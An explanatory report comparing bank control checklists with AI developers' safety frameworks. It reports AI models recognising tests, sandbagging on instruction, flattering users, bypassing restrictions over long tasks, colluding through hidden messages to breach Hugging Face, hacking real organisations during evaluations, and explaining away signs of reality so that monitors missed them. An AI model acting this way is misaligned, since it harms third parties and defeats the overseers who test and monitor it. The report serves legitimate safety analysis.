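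A test's scoring method can make it saturate sooner. ExploitBench contains 41 known software flaws and gives full credit if any of five attempts produces a complete attack. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 60% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in five, and a model that succeeds 95% of the time has a chance of almost 100%. The two would get nearly the same score, but the second is much more useful to a criminal who has only one chance before the target notices.

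A model's memory of published information can also inflate its scores, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but it gives little information about how close the model is to the next one. OpenAI has retired two cybersecurity tests it used for its High threshold. It is also considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table, the ones on tacit knowledge and unpublished procedures.

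Developers can write new tests from unpublished data, which a model cannot have seen in training, but such data are scarce. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. OpenAI built the test from 21 private results supplied by seven academics. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 83%, and a developer would struggle to place a threshold within that range.

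### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and it can make the results of safety tests misleading. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not rule out that this had lowered the model's measured rate of deception.

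Models have since come to recognise tests more often. When Apollo tested Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At Astra's maximum reasoning effort, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that Astra's successor shows even more signs of knowing when it is being tested, and he expects test results to become more misleading over time.

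Anthropic also looks for awareness of testing in a model's internal activity, because a model may not write down everything it recognises. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, evidence from the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. These rates are not comparable with Apollo's, which count only what a model writes. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

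How far tests understate misbehaviour depends on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in a share *p* of the situations it takes to be real. Testers will see misbehaviour in (1 − *a*) × *p* of their tests. If they see it in 1% of tests, the true rate is 2% when the model recognises half of them, but 20% when it silently recognises 95%.

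A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered, correctly, that the setting might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when the setting really is simulated, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

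To check the effect of test awareness, OpenAI had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' records in a simulation. Its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra also showed awareness of being tested more often, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Expressed awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though awareness that the models did not express might.

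These examples concern how a model behaves. To distort a test of what it can do, a model would have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Since Astra was following instructions, this is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it does so uninstructed. Still, Mowshowitz raises sandbagging as a worry about GPT-6.2's biology results, which fell slightly on the easier tests, though the fall could have a more ordinary cause, such as more refusals.

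### How developers allow for these errors

A safety margin works if it is larger than the error. The hypothetical developer allowed 5 points for prompts and tools its testers had not thought of. On Astra's tacit-knowledge test, the treatment of refusals alone changed the score by 27 points. A developer can reduce that error by testing a helpful-only version, but it has no similar way to measure the effect of tools nobody has tried yet.

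Outside testers can find things that the developer's tests miss. SecureBio gave Astra and Sol six tasks that involved rebuilding biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra without its biology restrictions reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. But Astra did worse than Sol on two of SecureBio's question-based tests, slightly on one and clearly on the other. Anyone who relied on those two tests would have missed the improvement in practical work. Outside testers often have little time, though. Apollo had three days with Astra, and the AISI could not complete some of its planned tests.

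Developers also combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI considers expert red-teaming, outside tests and earlier laboratory studies along with its question-based tests. This helps most when the methods have different weaknesses. The four tests in the table all ask for written answers, so they could all overstate what a novice would achieve at a laboratory bench. A trial like the one in Boston avoids that weakness, but it takes months, and developers may have released better models by the time the results are in. Once AI does much of the research behind risk assessments, Anthropic's policy also calls for analysts to consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence.

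When the evidence remains unclear, developers can act as if a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced in July 2025, while the Boston trial was still running, that the company would treat the agent as High in biology. OpenAI also treats Astra as High as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies may lead it to revise that classification. Access controls can limit how much a false alarm hinders legitimate researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos.

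OpenAI was less cautious about the higher biology threshold. It decided that Astra did not need Critical safeguards for biology because the model scored below the cutoff on all four of its current tests for that level. OpenAI acknowledges that the cutoff was hard to set for three of them, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Expert judgment on such questions can be far off. The experts and forecasters in the Boston study overestimated how often novices with AI would succeed by a factor of about five.

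## Which approach finds failures that nobody listed

The experts who misjudged the Boston novices were answering a question that someone had thought to ask. A deployment gate can also go wrong because nobody thought to ask about a failure. How well a control catalogue or a set of capability thresholds handles such a failure depends on how new it is.

### Listed failures, variants and unnamed failures

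A *listed failure* is one that the gate already guards against. If the dispute agent tries to refund $900 without an employee's approval, the refund limit stops it. A *variant* is a known kind of failure in a new form. Because the bank applies the limit to each dispute separately, a customer could open two disputes over one hotel bill and collect $450 on each without approval. An *unnamed failure* is one that nobody thought of. For example, the agent might leave notes in case files, later treat them as bank policy, and within a month refuse every claim about a hotel under a rule that no employee wrote.

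The distinctions between these are blurry. The bank could call the hotel rule a failure of "data governance", a term in the OCC's framework, and say it had already listed the problem. But a tester can't tell what to try from a name that broad. In other cases, researchers know a failure well and have a name for it, but the gate has no test for it.

### A list of controls and a list of dangers

A catalogue lists controls, and a frontier safety framework lists dangers. People wrote both lists from failures they had seen or could imagine, so either could just as easily be missing an entry.

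A missing entry matters more in one list than in the other, because some controls work whatever the cause of the failure. The $500 limit caps the loss on a dispute whether the agent misread a receipt, accepted a fraudster's claim or received a faulty update. The bank has staff recheck all refused claims to catch ordinary mistakes, but those checks would probably also reveal the hotel rule.

A capability test is narrower. The developer's 200 simulated hospital networks measure how well a model breaks into computers, but a model that fails on them might still be very good at talking a nurse into giving up her password. A high score can lead to broad safeguards, such as a monitor that reads all of a model's work and may detect problems unrelated to hospitals. But under an if-then rule, the developer has to add the monitor only if the model comes close to a threshold for a danger on the list.

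### What developers promise to look for

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, a group that studies how AI companies manage risk. They rated each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic came first with 34% overall, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

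The scores for unknown risks were much lower. No company got more than 10% for committing to look for new kinds of danger, and 10% is the mark for barely acknowledging a subject. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may turn up new risks, and NVIDIA says that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process designed to find a danger that isn't already on the list. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 51% overall, almost three times the median, but it would still get no more than 10% on unknown risks.

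Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, not their practice. Anthropic described *open-ended red-teaming*, in which testers look for anything that might go wrong, in 2022, but a company gets no credit for work that its framework doesn't mention. A company can also get credit for work it doesn't do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. The scores are also somewhat dated, since they cover Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The study didn't include bank catalogues, so it can't show whether banks look any harder for unlisted failures.

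### Four incidents

The table applies the same questions to four failures that developers have disclosed.

| Incident | Was it listed? | Did a threshold cover it? | What detected it? | What changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Known, but no launch test | No | Public use, after some testers had felt uneasy | Rollback; new test; bad behaviour can block a launch |
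| Long-running internal model, reported July 2026 | Only in the form seen on shorter tasks | No | Limited, monitored use by staff | Pause; tests based on the failures; monitoring of whole sessions |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Cheating was known; the agents' cooperation was largely new | Only the hacking skill | A security alert about credentials | Stronger isolation; wider monitoring; clearer rules for raising alarms |
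| Actions on real websites, reported October 2026 | A known habit, in everyday tasks | No | Anthropic's observation of its own tests and internal use | No live internet in internal evaluations |

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published principles for model behaviour discouraged it, but the launch gate included no test for it.

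The update did well on the tests OpenAI had, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. A larger trial would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion, because people tend to like flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this, and the company launched the update anyway. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began returning users to the old version.

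OpenAI then added sycophancy to its launch tests, which will help catch that particular failure. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgment, even when the measurements look good. The second change could do more to catch unnamed failures, since a tester can feel uneasy about a behavior before anyone has named it.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work for very long periods and often kept trying when it met a technical restriction. Earlier models had usually stopped and reported back to the user. The problem was a variant of an older one, but OpenAI had built its tests for shorter tasks, so the tests missed what the model might do with more time.

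In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. It took the model about an hour to get past the restrictions that should have stopped it. In another case, it evaded an automated check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. The customer with two $450 disputes evades a check in a similar way.

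OpenAI noticed the failures because it had restricted access to the model and was monitoring its use. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can interrupt it. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was minor. The replay is good evidence about those failures and close variants, but OpenAI could only replay failures it had already found.

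Although access was limited, the consequences also spread outside the company. Other people had seen the GitHub submission before OpenAI withdrew it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day its investigators connected suspicious activity on the company's own systems to the break-in at Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises to solve separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the exercises were scored than to steal the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of this raised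 their scores, because the agents were trying to satisfy a check that the company's version of the test didn't include.

Of the four incidents, this one comes closest to a failure that nobody had listed. Developers knew that models cheat on tests, but OpenAI discovered only during the investigation that agents without any tools for cooperating had occasionally found ways to cooperate in training. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold covered the skill involved, and the company had rated one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. But it was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure that skill, so the capability test gave the agents their opportunity.

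An internal team at OpenAI had seen part of the problem in late May, when it noticed an agent using a message board and some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy activity by the agents crashed a shared system. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the messages, and the hacking exercises resumed. The leaders of the response didn't know how significant the messages were. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals could have led to a faster response. When a failure has no name, nobody is responsible for it and there are no instructions for reporting it, which may partly explain why nothing came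 of the sighting in May.

The alert on 19 July came from an ordinary security control that flags unusual use of credentials, the digital keys that give access to a system. Whoever set it up only had to expect that an intruder would use credentials strangely, and didn't need to imagine 1,200 cooperating agents.

OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it hadn't switched them on for these evaluations. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result may benefit from hindsight, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors for the investigation. METR can't confirm this history of warnings and alerts, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of its investigation. The investigators spent six days at the company and left much of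 the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

The fourth incident is the least dramatic and the closest to a bank's work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed the limits of its web page reader. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

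A post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), summarises Anthropic's report on four unintended behaviours during evaluations of Claude. Claude was doing everyday tasks, such as searching the web and filling in forms, and in most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. OpenAI had described the same behaviour in July, so this was a variant of a known failure. It was also far too minor to meet Anthropic's sabotage threshold, which concerns catastrophes.

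Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the disclosure also prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of these failures, though vague tasks come up every day in real use. The bank can't make customers write clear complaints, even if its own instructions to the dispute agent are clear. If a merchant keeps its receipts behind a login page, the agent may try to get them anyway, and the merchant is more likely than the bank to notice.

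### When a routine check would have been enough

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but it had misunderstood its arrangement with Irregular, the company that built the test environments, and the connection was open. Neither company knew until the search, three months after the earliest incident.

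Anthropic had no evidence that the control worked, a mistake a bank auditor would recognise. A single attempt to connect would have shown that it didn't work. The hacking tests measured what the models could do to a target, but the testers also needed to know which targets the models could reach.

Spot checks of the records would probably not have revealed the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. A reviewer who picks 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random has about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and would need to pick about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Trying the connection once before each test takes much less work.

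The UK's AI Security Institute had a different problem, because it had deliberately given its models internet access. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tests would have passed a check that the connection matched the plan. The missing item was an instruction to avoid the internet, which the institute hadn't given its models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute has since stopped allowing internet access as standard in these tests.

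Anthropic has now asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices that looks very much like a control catalogue:

- Seal the test environment off from the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Confirm that each exercise has a solution.
- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access").
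- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

The second item might have made a large difference at OpenAI. The test behind the Hugging Face break-in had 898 exercises, and 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board. Somebody could have set them aside for a closer look, although a high failure rate doesn't prove that an exercise is impossible, and METR notes that it can be hard to tell.

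The same break-in showed a limit of the checklist. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environment, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Checking that the environment was closed off would have helped Anthropic, whose environment was open, more than OpenAI, which needed a second barrier and someone watching.

A routine check can also stop the harm without revealing the fault behind it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, it had changed its mind. It now thinks the models tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet and were reckless in trying to finish the task. In a simulated copy of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did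 so about 30% of the time. Tests before release hadn't revealed anything this serious. Anthropic believes a properly sealed environment would have prevented all the incidents. If so, Mythos 5 would still have had the fault, but Anthropic would have had less reason to look for it.

### Looking without a list

None of the four incidents in the table was discovered because a capability score crossed a threshold. Two other methods, open-ended red-teaming and monitored limited release, don't require anyone to name the failure in advance.

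For open-ended red-teaming, the bank might give ten employees two days with the dispute agent and ask them to find anything they wouldn't want a customer to see. One of them might dispute a hotel bill, receive a refusal that cites an unfamiliar policy, and ask who wrote it. Testers can follow up on odd results, but the method doesn't produce a failure rate to compare with a threshold, so acting on its findings depends on an executive who will delay a launch because an employee found something strange. OpenAI had testers like these for GPT-4o but overruled them.

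Developers can later add failures found this way to the checklist as ordinary tests. In exploratory case studies, Anthropic looks for specific examples of abstract threats, such as an agent that alters records, hides a change to a program or coaches a person to act on its behalf. Once somebody has seen an agent do this, developers can measure how often other models do the same and build safeguards against it.

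Red teams still tend to look for failures similar to those they already know. Anthropic says it had never run a test using a hacking exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. A tester might have thought of either feature alone, but apparently no one considered the combination until it arose by mistake.

In a monitored limited release, real users supply the combinations. Suppose the dispute agent has a failure that nobody listed and that occurs once in 2,000 disputes. If the bank gives the agent 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly disputes, the chance that the failure appears in the first month is about 39%. After six months it is 95%. By then the failure will have harmed three customers on average, compared with 30 if the agent had handled every dispute from the start. However, staff would have to handle most disputes manually for those six months,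 which the head of card services may find hard to accept.

The calculation also assumes that someone recognises the failure when it appears. If employees notice it only half the time, the chance of discovery after six months falls to about 78%. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with a small group of users, the failure was visible, but OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers.

Automated monitors can miss failures for a similar reason. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. A bank can reduce this risk by also tracking the results of an agent's actions, which don't depend on what the agent writes. A weekly refusal rate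 by type of merchant would show 100% for hotels, however well the agent justified each refusal.

Both lists therefore need controls that apply to failures nobody has described, such as credential alerts, spending limits, transaction counts and off switches. These ordinary controls fit more naturally into a checklist, though a capability framework can require similar monitoring, as OpenAI's now does for its most capable models. Catastrophic risks still call for capability thresholds, because nobody should rely on a limited release to discover that a model helps people make biological weapons.

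### What the public record leaves out

Four incidents are a small sample, and the companies involved chose to disclose them. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement, and Axios reports that Meta also disclosed hacking by its models in the following weeks. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations that the Claude models had broken into, and neither had noticed the break-in.

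Even a determined search can miss incidents. In its first search, Anthropic overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or greater severity, but most organisations that use AI would struggle to search on that scale.

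Outside investigators face pressures too. METR acknowledges that a report like its own could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

All four incidents come from AI developers, so they provide very little evidence of how often a bank's control review approves a system that later fails. A bank that discovered the hotel rule might correct it, repay its customers and never publish an account. A comparison based on public incidents would then make the bank's procedure look better than the developer's only because the developer published a report.

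Successful prevention also distorts the record. Suppose that, without any controls, a group of companies would suffer 100 listed failures and 20 unlisted ones. Their checklists prevent 95 of the listed failures and none of the unlisted ones. A complete public record would contain 25 incidents, 80% of them unlisted. A reader might conclude that checklists are nearly useless, although they prevented 95 of the 120 failures. If people notice only 5 of the 20 unlisted failures, the record shrinks to 10 incidents, half of them unlisted, and the reader underestimates the number of unlisted failures.

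A developer can sometimes observe a prevented failure by removing the safeguard in a setting where the failure would do no harm. In April 2026, Anthropic paused changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It suspected that this work had prevented worse incidents, so it tested the idea by training a model on 80 tasks on which models had cheated or could cheat. Anthropic found that, in simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The bank could run a similar test on a copy of the dispute agent with no refund limit and no access to real money, and count how often it tries to pay out more than $500.

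## How checklists go stale and capability frameworks get loosened

A test on a copy of the dispute agent shows the bank how well its refund limit works this year. By next year the agent may run on a different model, fraudsters will have found new tricks, and the employee who designed the test may have left. Both kinds of gate weaken with age, but usually in opposite ways. A control catalogue stays the same while the systems it covers change, whereas companies revise their frontier safety frameworks every few months and can use a revision to loosen their own requirements.

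### How a checklist goes stale

The simplest cause is that the technology changes while the checklist stays the same. When the bank wrote its access limits, the dispute agent could read records and issue refunds. Suppose a year later the developer adds memory that carries over between cases. None of the bank's eight controls covers what the agent may remember about a customer. As a rough illustration, suppose the controls catch 95% of the failures that matter at launch, and each year a tenth of the failures they caught change into ones they miss. After three years they catch 0.95 × 0.9³, or about 69%. The auditor still records eight passes out of eight, because the bank is still following every control.

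Producing evidence of compliance can also replace the original aim, as Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely check what people care about, such as whether a hospital treats its patients well. They check instead whether the hospital has a system for managing quality and whether that system leaves records, so the hospital puts its effort into the records. Power described two results: *decoupling*, where a compliance office produces the records and everyone else works as before, and *colonisation*, where staff start to treat the record as the job.

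At the bank, decoupling would mean a compliance officer fills in the review forms at the end of the month. Colonisation would mean reviewers stop calling merchants because the form has no box for a call. Even safety cases have become paperwork in some industries. In his book, Power interprets how auditing spread, mainly in Britain, but he did not measure how often either result occurs.

People may also satisfy a checklist item in a way that defeats its purpose. The bank keeps a list of cases that miss their legal deadline. An employee who can't settle a case in time could refuse it and invite the customer to apply again, which would set a new deadline. This would keep the case off the list but make the customer wait longer. It is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to improve their results on it. An AI agent that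 looks for ways around restrictions could find the same trick.

Lists also tend to grow. Adding an item is the obvious response to an incident. Removing one requires somebody to sign a decision that may look reckless later, while keeping it takes only a little of other people's time. If the bank adds six controls a year and removes one, its eight controls become 33 after five years. An audit team that divides 40 hours evenly among the controls goes from five hours on each to about 73 minutes, and spends as much time on the wording of the agent's greeting as on the refund limit.

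Finally, examiners can turn advice into requirements without anyone deciding to. Asking whether a bank validated a particular model in the past year is easier than judging whether it validates that model often enough. If an examiner criticises one bank for an 18-month gap, consultants will tell their other clients to validate every year. The next examiner then sees that most banks validate yearly and questions any that don't.

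### A stress test left unchanged

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American home loans and guarantee investors against borrowers' defaults. From September 2002, their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, required each company to hold enough capital to survive a simulated ten-year slump. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examines the part of the regulator's model that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform.

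They found two faults in the model. First, the regulator never changed its equations or re-estimated their parameters while the rule was in force, although lending changed a great deal in those years. For example, the model included a loan's age and down payment but not the borrower's credit score. Second, the simulated fall in house prices, which the regulator based on Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in the 1980s, was too mild. Each fault led the model to predict far smaller losses than the housing crash produced.

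In July 2008 the regulator's director still described both companies as adequately capitalised. The government took control of them that September, and they eventually needed about $187 billion from the Treasury.

The regulator had a legal reason not to change the model. Congress had required it to make the model public, and the equations were part of a regulation, so changing them meant proposing a new rule and inviting comments. These requirements protected the companies from arbitrary changes, but they also let the companies work out in advance which loans the model would rate as safe.

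The case is good evidence that institutions about to fail can keep passing a stress test built on an outdated model. But updating the equations would have corrected only one of the two faults, and a separate rule was also weak. It let the companies hold as little as 45 cents of capital for every $100 of loans they guaranteed for investors.

### One surgical checklist, two results

Surgery provides better evidence about checklists because researchers can count deaths before and after a hospital adopts one. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals, each in a different country. One item asks everyone in the operating theatre to introduce themselves by name and role. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes at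 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist. The Ontario figures below adjust for differences between patients.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% fell to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% fell to 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, both | No, neither |

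In Ontario, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. The checklist may have saved some lives there, but the interval excludes anything close to the halving in the eight hospitals, so too little data can't be the only reason the results differ.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, wrote in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study that the most likely explanation for its results was that many surgical teams hadn't really used the checklist. Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and they reported very high rates, but a nurse can tick the box for introductions when nobody has introduced themselves. In the eight hospitals, local teams trained the staff, and researchers recorded whether patients received six basic safety measures, such as antibiotics at the right time. The share of patients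 who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%.

Other explanations would make the checklist itself look less effective. Ontario's hospitals started with a death rate less than half that of the eight hospitals, so they had less room to improve. The eight hospitals had no comparison group, and they might have improved without the checklist or because researchers were watching. Three months may also be too short for a team to change how it works.

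A later study, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017), gives some support to Leape's view. It followed 14 South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary programme with training and coaching. The death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% over three years in these hospitals, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% in the state's other 44. The participating hospitals may have been better managed to begin with, so the programme may not explain all of the difference.

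If the bank accepts a completed form as proof that an employee reviewed a refund, it is relying on the kind of record that Ontario's hospitals produced.

### How advice about models hardened

In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the OCC asked banks to review each model at least once a year to decide whether it still worked and whether the existing validation was sufficient. A reviewer could spend a morning on a simple model and conclude that last year's validation was still sufficient, which is much less work than validating the model again.

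Some people nevertheless read the guidance as requiring validation every year. In October 2025 the OCC told community banks that they could choose how often and how thoroughly to validate their models, in proportion to their risks. It said its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation by these banks, and quoted those words again in April 2026. FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes the clarification as correcting earlier misinterpretations. The OCC also promised that examiners would not criticise a bank solely for how often it validates. This suggests that some examiners had done so, though the announcement gives no count of such cases.

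Regulators had also added more documents to the guidance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, the OCC published an examination booklet, and in 2021 the agencies issued a separate statement on models that detect money laundering. The OCC withdrew its own documents in April 2026. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* lists what regulators dropped from the new text, including the annual review, the term "model owner" and explicit duties for a bank's board.

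The April 2026 guidance is also explicitly non-prescriptive, and it includes a promise not to criticise banks for non-compliance. This may not stop it from being treated as mandatory again, because the agencies have largely made these assurances before. In 2018 they said that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law and that examiners would not criticise banks for violating it, and in 2021 they put both principles into a regulation. In 2025 the OCC still had to explain that annual validation was optional for small banks.

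### When nobody has to follow the advice

The opposite worry is that banks will ignore guidance that has no force. Effective challenge depends on the validator's influence, and some of that influence came from the examiner. When the head of card services wanted to skip a test, the validator could reply that an examiner would ask for it. If the bank believes the latest promise, the head of card services can answer that nobody will mark the bank down for skipping it.

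Suppose a small bank used to spend $40,000 a year validating a formula that hardly anyone relied on. Under the new guidance, it can spend that money on validating the model that decides a third of its loans, as the agencies want, but it can also spend the money on neither. American Banker's opinion piece criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, and some bankers are better placed to do so than others.

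It is too early to know which effect will be larger, because the guidance is less than eight months old. The surgical studies offer a loose comparison. Ontario's reporting requirement reached every hospital but may have produced mostly paperwork. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary programme improved, but fewer than a quarter of the state's hospitals completed it. If supervisors rely on advice alone, the best-run banks will probably benefit most, even though other banks probably need the help more.

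### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic's original policy had many features of a checklist, including fixed safety levels, tests every three months and a pause if safeguards fell behind. The table draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Dropped or loosened | Added or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | | Fixed safety levels; tests every three months; commitment to pause |
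| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months; no sixfold buffer; self-replication no longer triggers safeguards automatically | Threshold for AI research; written reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Commitment to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping moderately resourced states build weapons |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security against sophisticated insiders | |
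| 3.0, February 2026 | Commitment to pause; binding safeguards for later levels | Risk Reports; a public roadmap of safety goals; commitments tied to competitors' conduct |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all regular-clearance staff | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews; the company must disclose that it has made redactions |

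Some of the early rules went stale within a year. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required testers to use 1% of computing power for elicitation, but the company found that such specific methods can become outdated as research advances. The policy's threshold for *autonomous replication*, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, was a stopgap while Anthropic learned more about the threats. By October 2024, the company had decided that the abilities described in the threshold would not justify the stronger safeguards.

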